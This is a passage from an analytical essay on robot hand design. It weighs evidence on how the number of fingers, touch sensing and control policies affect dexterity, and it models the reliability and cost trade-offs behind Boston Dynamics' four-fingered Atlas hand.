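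Turning a cube to a requested orientation is the standard test. In the best-known early result, from 2019, OpenAI's five-fingered Shadow hand manipulated a Rubik's cube, following moves computed by a conventional solving program.

Richardson and colleagues published unusually full results for their four-fingered ISyHand, which had to turn a cube to a series of requested orientations. The hand worked on its own with its palm facing up, using a camera to track the cube and a policy trained in simulation. They ran it 30 times for up to two minutes and discarded ten runs because the camera system lost track of the cube. In the other 20, the hand reached an average of 6.1 orientations in a row, with a best of 16 and a worst of none. It dropped the cube three times and got stuck seven times.

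Two-finger grippers don't seem to have reoriented a cube this way with their fingers alone. But the hand managed only 6.1 orientations in two minutes, or about one every 20 seconds. A gripper that put the cube on a table and picked it up from another side might be just as fast. The hand's main advantage would be in places without a table, but it can't yet make much use of that because it has to keep its palm up to stop the cube from falling.

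Holding one object while handling another is closer to everyday work. In *Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2026), a robot arm with a four-fingered LEAP or Allegro hand had to do this with objects of varying sizes, shapes and starting positions. The paper presents this ability as a key advantage of such hands over parallel-jaw grippers. A gripper can manage the easy cases, such as pushing a drawer shut with the mug it is holding, and a second arm would cover many of the others. The ability would still help a robot with only one free arm, but four fingers were enough to provide it.

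There are some striking demonstrations of tool use but few statistics. The best-documented example is probably the five-fingered hand in *EgoScale*, which used tongs and a syringe on its own. People's Daily Online's *Getting a grip* (2026) reports that a pair of robot hands won a contest at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August by picking up a screwdriver and tightening 18 screws in under five minutes. That is a respectable speed, but it was a single winning performance, and the article doesn't say whether a person was controlling the hands.

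The most delicate demonstration is embroidery. AGILINK's *Chinese robot hand learns Suzhou embroidery* (2026) announced that a master embroiderer, Fu Xianghong, had taught the company's robot hand the basic techniques of the traditional craft. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that the hand, an OmniHand 3 Ultra, learned to split strands of silk, thread a needle, stretch fabric over a frame and stitch. The evidence is a video, and there doesn't seem to be a published number of attempts or success rate. It is also unclear how much the hand did without a person's help.

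Even if the hand is reliable, embroidery may not require all its fingers. Threading a needle takes a small pinch and good eyesight, and surgeons do very fine work through robots with two-jaw instruments. Splitting a strand of silk is probably a better argument for a hand, because the fingers have to work against each other.

So far, there is little evidence that more fingers help with fine assembly. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2025) shows a five-fingered hand putting a peg in a hole, but Google DeepMind's policy has succeeded at precise insertion with a two-finger gripper in about 90% of attempts. Published success rates like that are much rarer for hands, so it is hard to find a useful assembly task on which hands clearly do better.

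### The same hand with two fingers switched off

Demonstrations from different laboratories vary in too many ways to isolate the effect of the number of fingers. A fair test would change the number of fingers and keep the robot, tasks and learning method the same. *Transferring Contact, Not Just Motion* (Atar, Huang and Yip, 2026), from the University of California San Diego, came close to this, although it was mainly a test of a control method.

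The researchers tested the five-fingered Wuji hand, which has 20 driven joints, and the same hand with two fingers disabled, which left 12. They also tested an Inspire hand, which has five fingers but only six motors. A person recorded 50 demonstrations with each version, all on the same humanoid robot. The robot then had to reach for an object and lift it on its own, with ten trials per object. The table gives average success rates for the six kinds of object that they tested with every hand and all three control methods: toy fruit, a marker pen, an ice-cream scoop, tongs, stacked cups and an egg.

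| Control method | Wuji, three fingers | Wuji, five fingers | Inspire, five fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Action Diffusion, an earlier method | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| Standard policy | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| New policy that also uses finger forces | 60% | 80% | 88% |

With the new policy, the robot succeeded 20 percentage points more often with five fingers than with three, but the difference was only two points with the worst method. Poor control can therefore hide the value of extra fingers, and may have done so in the studies of artificial hands for people. As policies improve, the case for more fingers could get stronger, at least for hands like this one.

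But better control helped more than two extra fingers. The three-fingered version with the new policy beat the five-fingered version with the standard one, by 60% to 47%. Extra driven joints didn't help, since the Inspire hand did best with every method despite having fewer than a third as many motors as the full Wuji hand.

The benefit also depended on the object. With the new policy, three fingers did as well as five on the cups and the egg, but lifted the marker in only 30% of trials, compared with 90% for five fingers. Three fingers crumbled a soft cookie every time, while five fingers succeeded in 70% of trials. Atar and colleagues didn't try a greasy bun with three fingers because they expected the fingers to make too little contact for a stable grip.

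Almost any two-finger gripper can lift a marker, so the three-fingered version probably did badly because it was a five-fingered hand with parts switched off. Its palm and thumb suit five fingers, whereas a designer who wanted three would space them to oppose one another. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much worse a well-designed three-fingered hand would perform than a five-fingered one. It also covers only reaching and lifting, where a multi-fingered hand has the least advantage over a gripper.

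### From two fingers to five with a person in control

Liconti and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested harder movements. They built a set of 18 tasks, of which 12 involve moving an object with the fingers and six involve only grasping. The tasks include using scissors and chopsticks, unscrewing a threaded part and turning a wheel. A person controlled versions of the ORCA hand that had 2 to 16 degrees of freedom, so the results reflect the hand and the controls more than the robot's intelligence.

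The score for each task is 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed. Correctness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the task the hand completed, such as the share of notches it moved an object past. Speed is the average time people take with their own hands divided by the robot's time. A robot that completes the whole task but takes ten times as long as a person scores 0.82, so the score mostly measures whether a hand can do the task at all.

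More complex hands scored better overall. Going from two fingers to three improved scores a lot, but going from three to five made little difference unless the fingers could also move sideways. The pattern varied from task to task. These results are the most direct evidence on the number of fingers, and they suggest that the correlation in Fabisch and colleagues' review comes largely from the difference between two-fingered hands and hands with more fingers.

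The test's design puts grippers at a disadvantage. Liconti and colleagues wanted to measure the fingers alone, so they used rails and rods to stop the robot getting help from gravity, its palm or large arm movements. Grippers rely on that help for much of their real work. They also took the tasks from lists of human hand movements, though they merged some to avoid penalising hands with fewer fingers. The large gain from a third finger is therefore a gain in finger skill, and the gain in finished jobs could be much smaller.

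A robot hand doesn't need a separate sideways joint for every finger. The five-fingered hand in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* has a single joint that moves the ring and little fingers sideways together. Its designers saw no loss of ability from this, and the hand could spread wide enough to hold a 200 mm object between the thumb and those two fingers.

A hand's design can also matter more than its number of joints. Richardson and colleagues trained three four-fingered hands in simulation to turn a cube, using the same learning method and a very long training run. The ISyHand, with 18 joints, typically managed 70 turns in a 20-second test. The Allegro and LEAP hands, with 16 joints each, managed 69 and 71. Locking the ISyHand's two palm joints left it with 16 as well, and it then managed 60. The palm joints helped the ISyHand, but the other two hands did about as well without them.

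After a much shorter training run, the full ISyHand made about 31 turns, while the others made 22 to 24. Better mechanics may therefore make a skill quicker to learn without improving final performance. However, these figures come only from simulation, and the real ISyHand was far slower.

### An experiment with removable fingers

None of these studies compares the full range of hands, from a good gripper to a five-fingered hand, on useful work. Liu and colleagues included two-finger grippers, but the hands they compared also differed in size, strength and thumb length. Atar and colleagues did not test a gripper, and Liconti and colleagues did not allow the hands any help from the arm or surroundings.

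A better experiment would start with a human-sized, five-fingered hand with removable fingers. Researchers would test it with all five, then without the little finger, then without the ring finger as well. They would also test a strong two-finger gripper and a purpose-built three-fingered hand, so that the comparison included hands designed to have fewer fingers, not just a five-fingered hand with some removed. They would mount every version on the same two-armed robot, with the same cameras and touch sensors.

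The tasks should be chosen at random from records of real jobs, such as a week of work by cleaners, mechanics and warehouse staff. The robot should be free to use tables, walls, gravity and its other arm, as it would at work. Researchers would record whether the robot finished each task and how long it took.

Skilled operators would first do the tasks by controlling the robot, after the same amount of practice with each device. A policy would then do the same tasks, after training on the same number of hours of demonstrations per device. If operators could finish some tasks only with five fingers, even after many attempts, that would support the claim that those tasks physically require five fingers. If only the policy did better with five fingers, the extra fingers would be making the tasks easier to learn or control.

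The experiment would need many more attempts than usual. Reliably telling a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 attempts with each device, compared with ten per object in Atar and colleagues' study. Testing five devices would take 1,000 attempts per round, or 50 hours of robot time at three minutes each, so both rounds would take 100 hours. Recording the demonstrations would take longer, but the whole experiment would still be small compared with the datasets companies already collect.

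## Is the shortage one of touch and control rather than fingers?

Robots may be clumsy mainly because they feel little and react poorly. Extra fingers won't help a robot hold an egg if it can't feel the egg slipping, and a robot that feels the slip may still grip too hard and crush it. Fabisch and colleagues suggest that the human hand's main advantage may be sensing and control, and that engineers should copy what the hand does rather than how it looks.

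### Brooks's argument about touch

The best-known version of this argument comes from Rodney Brooks, who also criticised how long factories take to choose a gripper. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which plan to train humanoid robots on video of people at work, are collecting the wrong data. His argument has five premises:

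1. Humanoid robots make economic sense only if they can take over manual jobs as they are, which requires human-level dexterity.
2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
3. Machine learning has had its great successes where engineers first put the raw data into a suitable form.
4. Nobody has developed a comparable way to capture, store and replay touch.
5. Video of people's hands shows how they move but not what they feel.

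Brooks supports the third premise with three examples. Speech recognition software first splits sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering. Image recognition software has a structure modelled on animals' visual systems, so it can recognise a cat anywhere in a picture. Language models start from text that other software has divided into words and parts of words.

This argument by analogy is the weakest part of the case. Brooks himself notes that language models became fluent without the experience of the physical world that most researchers thought they would need. The fourth premise is also becoming less true. Brooks describes a device from MIT that holds a robot hand about 10 cm from a person's own hand and makes it copy their finger movements. Sensors on the robot hand record touch, while the person feels the forces on its joints. *Dex-X* (2026) describes another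 approach, which learns from videos of people and uses simulation to add the missing sense of touch.

The fifth premise is sound, so the argument depends mostly on the second and on whether robots need touch as much as people do. None of the premises concerns the number of fingers, and Brooks expects many future humanoids to have two-finger grippers.

### What people lose with numb fingertips

Numbing the fingertips removes touch there while leaving the muscles and joints working. Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb, and she fumbles repeatedly and can't pick up a match that has fallen on the table. She eventually lights one, but takes about four times as long.

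Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, tested 11 people more systematically. The participants moved metal pegs 6 mm thick into holes 6.5 mm wide, before and after a surgeon numbed the thumb, index and middle finger of one hand. They could still move their numbed fingers as far as before, but could no longer distinguish two points 15 mm apart on a fingertip. Before the numbing, they could distinguish points 3 to 4 mm apart.

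Everyone could still do the task with a numb hand, but they took longer, pressed with different forces and had to watch what they were doing. In the first experiment, people's eyes normally moved about 0.16 seconds ahead of their hand as they placed the pegs, but only 0.07 seconds ahead when the hand was numb. Practice didn't clearly help, even over 160 placements. In the second experiment, injections of salt water didn't produce the same changes, so the injection itself did not cause them.

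The effect of numbness on grip force seems to depend on the grasp. Johansson and Westling found that people with numb fingertips squeezed too hard when they pinched an object. In a later experiment, reported in *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people lifted a 665-gram object with three or five fingers. With numb fingers, they used about the same force as before and dropped nothing, even when all three fingers in the grip were numb. The researchers suggest that feeling elsewhere in the hand and forearm may have helped, and they note that the objects in the earlier experiments were lighter.

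These experiments show that people need touch to be quick and deft, but can finish some delicate tasks without it if they can see. The experiments may overstate how much a robot needs touch, because the participants had learned to use their hands with touch and then suddenly lost it, whereas a robot could learn without it from the start. They may also understate the need, because people with numb fingertips can still feel with the rest of the hand, while many robots have no sense of touch at all.

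One of Brooks's readers raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that videos show her dexterity is very different from other people's and well short of what factory work requires. He added that nobody without touch could find the right object in a pocket they can't see into.

### Switching a robot's touch on and off

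In Fabisch and colleagues' review of robot hands, the 13 hands with touch sensing tended to have shown more kinds of skill than the 80 without it. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.45, which means that if you pick one hand from each group at random, the one with touch sensing will have shown more kinds of skill about 72% of the time, counting ties as half.

This evidence is weak, partly because it covers only 13 hands, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.13 to 0.73. Hands that had touch sensing and could fit around a rail also got automatic credit for one skill, sliding along a handrail. Hands whose fingers move sideways had about the same advantage as hands with touch, so the review can't show that touch matters more than mechanics. Fabisch and colleagues warn that their result "may not be meaningful", partly because many of the papers that used touch reduced it to a simple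 contact signal.

Experiments that add or remove touch on the same robot are more useful. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested real grippers with six types of touch sensor. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated gripper, and *Dex-X* includes a test of a real robot hand.

| Robot | Task | Attempts per version | Success without touch | Success with touch |
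|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grippers | Move a can of unknown weight | 120 | 69% | 78% |
| Simulated gripper | Insert a tube into a hole | 100 | 31% | 99% |
| Real robot hand | Pick up a cube | 30 | 37% | 93% |

For each of six sensors, Zorin and colleagues trained two policies on the same demonstrations, one with touch readings and one without. The first row combines the results for all six, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Adding readings from a $27 contact microphone raised the success rate from 65% to 90%, while adding them from a $965 sensor with a camera inside the fingertip lowered it from 95% to 80%. Even without touch readings, success ranged from 50% to 95% depending on which sensor was on the fingers. The sensors differ in friction and shape, so a better fingertip surface may sometimes help more than a sense of touch.

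In the tube test, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled the gripper. It used guidance it had written itself from recorded demonstrations, but had no extra training on robot data. In one attempt, it pushed the tube straight down and then to the left, backing off each time as the soft fingertips deformed. When it pushed to the right, the fingertips deformed less, so it kept pushing and the tube went in. Without touch sensing, it tended to press, retreat and try again at nearly the same angle.

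On the same task, an older policy that could also use touch succeeded only 24% of the time, so the robot needed both the touch signal and a policy that could interpret it. This fits Brooks's view, also in his essay, that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas robots usually learn to go straight from what they sense to their next action.

Adding touch to a real robot can also fail to help. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-only policies with versions that had touch on six tasks and found no meaningful difference. The researchers suspect that the sensors covered too little of the robot and that the policies were poor at turning touch readings into suitable actions.

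Most of the tests on more dexterous hands favour touch:

- In *Dex-X*, the hand picked up the cube in 28 of 30 attempts with vision and touch, 14 with touch but no vision, and 11 with vision but no touch. In simulation, removing touch did less harm, lowering success from 58% to 45% on a looser measure of accuracy.
- *TransDex* (2026) tested transparent objects, which are hard for cameras to see. Without touch, the robot started to rotate a glass cup before its fingers had reached it.
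- *TouchWorld* (2026) reports that removing touch hurt performance on six real tasks more than removing any other part of the system.
- *Evo-DexBench* (2026) found that touch helped on most of 30 tasks, especially turning objects and operating things with moving parts. However, the version without touch also lost its targets for how hard to press, so this test combines touch with control.

Touch may sometimes speed up learning more than it extends what the hand can do. In *The Role of Touch* (2025), a simulated five-fingered hand could turn an object to requested orientations using vision alone. Adding fingertip sensors increased consecutive successes by up to 26% and made learning about three times as fast. OpenAI's early work with a real hand also succeeded without touch sensing, and OpenAI was surprised to conclude that "tactile sensing is not necessary to manipulate real-world objects"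 (quoted in *Learning tactile perception from high-bandwidth single-point sensing*, 2026).

### Cameras that see force

The strongest reply to Brooks is that robots have since done delicate work without a sense of touch. He cited Benjie Holson's list of household tasks as evidence of what robots couldn't do, and gave cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand as an example. Three months later, Physical Intelligence showed a robot with grippers doing this.

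Holson told Scientific American that the company's robots have no force sensing, although he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require it. He says a wrist camera shows force indirectly, because the rubber on the fingers bends as the robot grips, and the knife bends and squashes the bread as the robot spreads.

*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) supports this explanation. Touch helped most when the robot had no wrist camera, which suggests that the two partly supply the same information. But on all three tasks with the most contact, a robot with touch and no wrist camera did better than one with a wrist camera and no touch. The study used only one robot and one type of sensor.

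A robot can also use touch during training and work without it afterwards. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that a simulated robot trained this way inserted a tube 92% of the time using vision alone. Its success rate fell to 88% when the lighting changed and to 58% when the camera conditions changed. In *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026), software predicted touch signals from camera images and recovered much of the benefit of real sensors.

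These methods can't supply information that the camera doesn't capture. Two electrical sockets may look identical even if one is much tighter. A camera also can't film fingers feeling for keys in a pocket, and Holson says nobody yet knows how robots will do that without touch.

Physical Intelligence's results refute only part of Brooks's argument, by showing that some delicate tasks don't require a sense of touch. The robot learned these tasks from demonstrations in which people controlled it, so the results don't show that robots can learn them from video of people alone. The robot also failed often, and touch might have prevented some of those failures.

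### Do fingers and touch need each other?

Touch sensing and extra fingers may each make the other more useful. More fingers touch an object in more places, so they can provide more information about its shape and movement. They also hide more of the object from the camera, which makes touch more useful. If the robot feels a pen start to roll between two fingertips, a two-fingered gripper can do little except squeeze harder, while a third finger could stop the pen.

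There is little evidence that touch helps more when a hand has more fingers. The hand in *Dex-X* needed touch to pick up a cube reliably, which two-finger grippers often do with cameras alone, so hands with more fingers may depend more on touch. But the simulated gripper had only two fingers and still gained 68 percentage points from touch. In Atar and colleagues' experiment, a new policy that also used finger forces raised success by 27 points with three fingers and 33 with five. That six-point difference is too small to settle the question, and the policy had changed in other ways too.

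For some tasks, we can already tell whether the robot lacked touch, control or fingers. If a gripper fails to insert a tube without touch but succeeds 99% of the time with it, it didn't need more fingers. Better policies removed most of the early failures of Generalist's grippers, so those failures came from poor control. But even with excellent touch, a one-motor gripper can't turn a key freely between its fingertips or hold a drill while pulling its trigger.

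For many useful tasks, such as buttoning a shirt or connecting cables inside a computer, it is harder to tell whether fingers, touch or control is the main limit, because existing experiments don't vary all three on the same task. Poor touch and control probably cause more of today's failures than a shortage of fingers, given how much robots have improved without new hands. As touch and control improve, a larger share of the remaining failures should come from the hand itself.

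## What does each added finger cost, and when does it pay?

As touch and control improve, more of a robot's remaining failures come from its hand, and adding fingers might prevent some of them. But each finger costs money, takes up space and adds parts that can break. A fifth finger is worth having only if the extra work the robot can do with it outweighs these drawbacks.

### Fitting a motor into a finger

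A driven joint needs a motor, gears, a position sensor and wiring. In a human-sized hand, these parts must fit in a space about as wide as a finger. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* points out that a human hand has about as many degrees of freedom as some entire humanoid robots.

Small motors are weak, so they need a lot of gearing. Suppose a fingertip has to push with 20 newtons, 8 cm from the knuckle. The knuckle joint has to supply 1.6 newton-metres of torque. If a motor that fits in the finger produces 0.01 newton-metres, its gears have to multiply that torque by at least 160.

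This gearing makes the finger stiff when something pushes on it. The gear ratio of 160 multiplies the motor's resistance to being sped up, as felt at the joint, by 160², or 25,600. When the hand hits a table, the motor can't speed up quickly enough to let the finger give way, so the gear teeth absorb the impact. A motor with four times the torque would need a ratio of only 40, which would reduce the multiplier to 1,600, but it would be bulkier.

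Robot hands get hit a lot. In Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist Meet Karl*, an engineer explains that a hand for Atlas has to handle heavy objects and not break when the robot hits it on a table or falls over.

Moving the motors to the forearm and pulling the fingers with tendons keeps knocks from reaching the motors directly. But a tendon loses some of its pull wherever it slides around a bend. The fraction that gets through is e^(−μθ), where μ is the friction coefficient and θ is the total bend angle in radians. With μ = 0.1 and bends totalling 180 degrees, the finger receives only 73% of the motor's pull. The rubbing also wears the tendon, which can stretch or snap. *The Future of Robotics Is in Good Hands* calls forearm motors complex, expensive and fragile. It reports that researchers at MIT have instead used a new type of actuator to build a motorised finger close to human size, though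 with compromises.

### How long would a hand last?

A simple model shows how quickly extra actuators can reduce a hand's reliability. Suppose an actuator lasts 50,000 hours on average, a figure chosen only for illustration. The model makes four assumptions:

1. An actuator is equally likely to fail in any hour, however old it is.
2. One failure doesn't make another more likely.
3. The hand stops working as soon as any actuator fails.
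4. Nothing else in the hand breaks.

The chance that one actuator survives for *t* hours is then e^(−t/50,000). The chance that all *n* actuators in a hand survive that long is e^(−nt/50,000), so the hand's mean life is 50,000/*n* hours. The last column of the table is for a robot with two such hands that works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year.

| Actuators per hand | Example | Mean life of a hand | Chance of lasting 1,000 hours | Failures per robot per year |
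|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-finger gripper | 50,000 h | 98% | 0.2 |
| 6 | Inspire's simpler five-fingered hand | 8,330 h | 89% | 1.2 |
| 13 | Atlas's four-fingered hand | 3,850 h | 77% | 2.5 |
| 16 | The Atlas hand with a little finger | 3,130 h | 73% | 3.1 |
| 22 | Sharpa Wave, five fingers | 2,270 h | 64% | 4.2 |

The table shows that the number of actuators affects how long a hand lasts more than the number of fingers does. A five-fingered hand with six motors should outlast a four-fingered hand with 13, if its motors are as good and the links between its joints hold up. However, the lifetimes in the table are not measured, and the real hands use actuators of different quality.

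Real hands don't fit the model's assumptions. Motors and gears wear out, so a factory can prevent some failures by replacing old parts on a schedule. One bad fall can break several joints at once. Tendons can also matter more than motors. If each of 22 joints also relied on a tendon with a mean life of 10,000 hours, the hand's mean life would fall from 2,270 hours to about 380.

Sharing a load could have the opposite effect. When a hand carries a heavy handle, a fourth finger, not counting the thumb, reduces each finger's share of the load from a third to a quarter. A ball bearing's life is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of its load, so the finger bearings would last about 2.4 times as long. If whole actuators followed the same rule, and the thumb's load didn't change, the 16-actuator hand would last about 5,500 hours, longer than the 13-actuator one. The benefit is limited to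 heavy grips that all the fingers share, and doesn't extend to impacts, such as the hand hitting a table.

The biggest change comes from letting the hand keep working after it loses a finger. Suppose the thumb has four actuators and every other finger has three, as on Atlas. The hand stops if any thumb actuator fails, but it can lose other fingers as long as enough remain for the job. The table shows the average time until the hand stops.

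| Fingers the job needs besides the thumb | Four-fingered hand | Five-fingered hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,310 h | 8,610 h |
| 3 | 3,850 h | 6,010 h |
| 4 | Can't do the job | 3,130 h |

For example, the four-fingered hand runs for an average of 3,850 hours before its first failure, which has a 9 in 13 chance of being outside the thumb. If it is, and two fingers and the thumb are enough to keep working, the hand runs for another 5,000 hours on average before one of its ten essential actuators fails. Its average working life is therefore 3,850 + (9/13 × 5,000), or about 7,310 hours.

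An extra finger therefore makes the hand less reliable if the job needs every finger, but more reliable if the finger is a spare. It always adds repairs, though a spare lets the owner postpone some of them. This works only if a failed finger goes limp or folds out of the way, since one that jams half closed could block the others. The control policy must also be able to do the job without that finger.

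Human hands have this kind of reserve. In Fast Company Middle East, Jonathan Aitken, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, describes the human hand as light and powerful, with "significant redundancy in movement". He thinks copying the human form makes it harder to build robust, efficient robots.

### How Atlas got its fourth finger

Boston Dynamics added fingers to Atlas gradually. The older, hydraulic Atlas had a claw with one fixed finger and one moving finger. According to IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Robot Gains New Skills*, the company first showed the claw in a 2022 beer advertisement, in which the robot carried a keg.

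Dorn's *How the Gripper ‘Hand’ on the Boston Dynamics Atlas Humanoid Robot* describes two later versions of the gripper. GR1 had two fingers, which were good for light lifting. GR2 added a thumb that could oppose the other two fingers, so it could grasp in more ways. It also had seven degrees of freedom, touch sensors, and cameras in the palm. According to heise online's *Three-finger gripper*, the swivelling thumb gives GR2 much of the range of a five-fingered hand.

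The four-fingered hand followed in October 2026. Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) explains that the company designed the earlier seven-DoF hands to grasp many kinds of object and wanted the new ones to manipulate them too. The company also wanted the new hand to be strong, easy to simulate, cheap to make and repair, and similar enough to a human hand for the robot to learn from human demonstrations.

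The thumb has four degrees of freedom and the other three fingers have three each, for a total of 13. All 13 actuators are the same type and sit in the joints as replaceable modules, so a technician can change one without rebuilding the hand. Губайловский reports that no fragile cables run through the joints, which removes a common cause of failure.

The design gained several abilities:

- **Tools with triggers.** Atlas can hold a drill, nail gun or welding torch and work the trigger with a separate finger. In a company video, 김 reports, it picked up a drill bit, fitted it into a drill and made a hole in a piece of wood.
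- **Turning objects in the hand.** It turned a small nut onto a bolt with its fingertips, rotated a drumstick and moved two golf balls around at once. The mechanics of regrasping with hard fingertips favour a fourth finger for such movements.
- **Near-human size.** The hand is about as big as a large person's, so it fits tools and spaces made for people. Its fingers can spread much further apart than human ones.

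The company says Atlas can still carry more than 45 kg with its new hands. Губайловский adds that earlier versions could lift more than they needed to, so the engineers slightly reduced the grip force to make the hand easier to control. If so, a little finger that mainly helped carry heavy loads would have been of limited use.

The evidence for all these abilities comes from the company's own descriptions and video. It shows that four fingers can do the tasks, but not how often the hand succeeds or how long it lasts.

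### A day with two fingers bound together

The engineers considered several designs, including some with different numbers of thumbs, before settling on four fingers. Alberto Rodriguez told 김 that they used simulations and 3D-printed mock-ups. *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* (Фокин, 2026) reports that staff also bound their little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do. The engineers concluded that a fifth finger wasn't worth three more actuators.

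In the failure model, those three actuators raise the hand's failure rate by 23%. 김 also mentions higher power use, more parts and more maintenance. Boston Dynamics' technology chief, Zack Jackowski, similarly said in Europa Press that a fifth finger would add cost, bulk and a risk of breakdowns without any decisive practical advantage.

The trial was a sensible way to look for obvious problems. It was quick and cheap, and it could have exposed a common task that the simulations had missed.

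The trial is weak evidence, though, that robots don't need a little finger. The bound finger could still press on a hammer handle, widen the grip and add strength, so the trial, like the experiments with splinted hands, mostly tested whether the finger has to move separately. But the trial was too harsh in another way, because binding also restricted the ring finger, which a four-fingered robot can move freely.

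A day is also too short to reveal rare problems. If a person needs the little finger for some task once every five working days, a one-day trial has only about a 20% chance of including that task. With ten people, the chance rises to about 90%, but only if they all do similar work. Robotics engineers probably don't often repair engines or clean hotel rooms, so their trials could miss problems that arise in those jobs.

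The participants could also use their other hand, and they may have hoped to justify a simpler design. A stronger trial would have had mechanics and cleaners work with the finger bound for several weeks, and compared their speed and mistakes with those on normal days. Boston Dynamics' decision is more persuasive as a judgement about costs, which its engineers know well, than as evidence about human work.

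### Why other companies keep five fingers

Atlas has an unusual hand for a humanoid robot. In the summary of *Robot Hands for Modern AI and Real Work*, its post on the new hand, Boston Dynamics says the industry commonly chooses a close replica of the human hand. *Humanoid hand* makes the stronger claim that the leading developers had converged on five fingers by April 2026, but it counts Atlas among them, even though Atlas had three fingers at the time.

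Companies that choose five fingers expect them to help robots use human tools and learn from human movement. 1X aims for the hands of its household humanoid, Neo, to match or surpass what human hands can do. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* quotes the company's list of Neo's abilities, including picking coins out of a wallet, installing light bulbs, zipping a jacket, plugging in a USB-C charger and using sign language.

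Most of these tasks are weak arguments for five fingers. Robots with two-finger grippers have opened zips and plugged in cables, and a woman with a two-finger prosthesis screwed in a light bulb at the Cybathlon. Sign language is the clear exception, because the letters I, J and Y in American Sign Language all use a raised little finger, and a four-fingered hand could at best approximate them. A robot that has to sign needs five fingers, but few manual jobs include signing.

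The companies also make very different choices about motors. Dezeen reports that Tesla moved the motors of its newest Optimus hand to the forearm. Tesla has advertised 22 degrees of freedom for the hand, while Figure gave 16 for the hands of its Figure 02 robot. Inspire, a Chinese supplier, makes five-fingered hands with six to 22 driven degrees of freedom. These counts come from the manufacturers.

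DH-Robotics' hand has five fingers but only 13 driven degrees of freedom, the same number as Atlas's four-fingered hand. If each degree of freedom needs one actuator, the simple failure model gives both hands the same mean life. A fifth finger therefore doesn't have to add three actuators. A designer can make it follow the ring finger through a linkage, which adds parts and width but no motor. Another option is to take motors away from other fingers, which makes those fingers less capable.

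Boston Dynamics preferred fewer fingers with more control over each. For turning a nut or pulling a trigger, this is probably the better use of 13 motors. For holding a long handle, a little finger that moves with the ring finger might be better, and it would still provide most of what a little finger adds to a power grasp.

### Cheaper hands and longer tests

The parts for a hand with many joints have become much cheaper, at least in research. In 2023, the LEAP hand's designers put its cost at about $2,000, an eighth of the cost of the Allegro hand, which also has 16 joints. Richardson and colleagues later put the materials for the 18-motor ISyHand at about $1,300, or $72 per motor. These figures come from the designers and leave out much of what a buyer pays for, such as factory assembly, a warranty and the seller's profit. A hand that survives years of knocks will also need better parts.

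Large production runs could reduce the price of those better parts, but they also make small savings on each hand more valuable. Boston Dynamics has announced plans for a factory that could build 30,000 robots a year. With two hands per robot, three extra actuators on each hand would add up to 180,000 actuators a year. Using one type of actuator for every joint lets the company order more of the same part and stock fewer kinds of spares.

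Reliability is harder to establish than price. Rodriguez told IEEE Spectrum that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off" and that many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes the magazine's conclusion that human-sized hands with everything packed inside are fragile, expensive or both, and for now suit only research and demonstrations. Rodriguez sells a competing design, but Agility's customers also put durability ahead of dexterity. Tuddenham reports that most companies give humanoid hands only simple factory tasks because actuators aren't yet good enough for complex ones.

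1X has published some of the more specific durability claims. Koetsier reports in *Neo's amazing new hands* that the company says it has put its hands through millions of test cycles and its wrist joints through more than two million under load. The hands are also rated IP68 for dust and water protection, so Neo can wash them after preparing food.

A busy robot could reach two million cycles in months. If its wrist moves once every five seconds, it completes 720 cycles an hour and reaches two million after about 2,800 hours, or seven months at 4,800 hours a year. The two-million figure is for the wrist, which has more room for strong parts than a finger does. A buyer would also need to know how many joints 1X tested, how many failed, and how heavy the loads were.

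Research hands have had much shorter tests. The designers of the ORCA hand, which Liconti and colleagues used to compare different numbers of fingers, reported about 20 hours of continuous operation without a hardware failure. That is good for a laboratory hand, but at 95% confidence it is compatible with a mean life as short as seven hours.

A manufacturer would need about 11,500 hours of operation without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a hand has a mean life of at least 3,850 hours. Sixteen hands running day and night would accumulate those hours in a month. A large company could afford this test, but it would not reveal parts that wear out in the sixth month, so some of the hands would have to run for much longer. The hands should also hit things during the test, as they would at work.

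### When is the fifth finger worth it?

Suppose a little finger adds $600 to the price of each hand, or $1,200 per robot, and the robot lasts three years, so the finger costs $400 a year to buy. Assume also that its three actuators fail at the rate in the simple model, that the robot stops for every repair, and that each hour of the robot's work is worth $20. The table shows how much extra work the finger would have to make possible to pay for itself.

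| Use | Working hours per year | Cost of each failure | Yearly cost of the finger | Extra work needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory with spare hands ready | 4,800 | $500 | $690 | 0.7% |
| Factory where a failure stops the line | 4,800 | $5,000 | $3,280 | 3.4% |
| Home | 500 | $500 | $430 | 4.3% |

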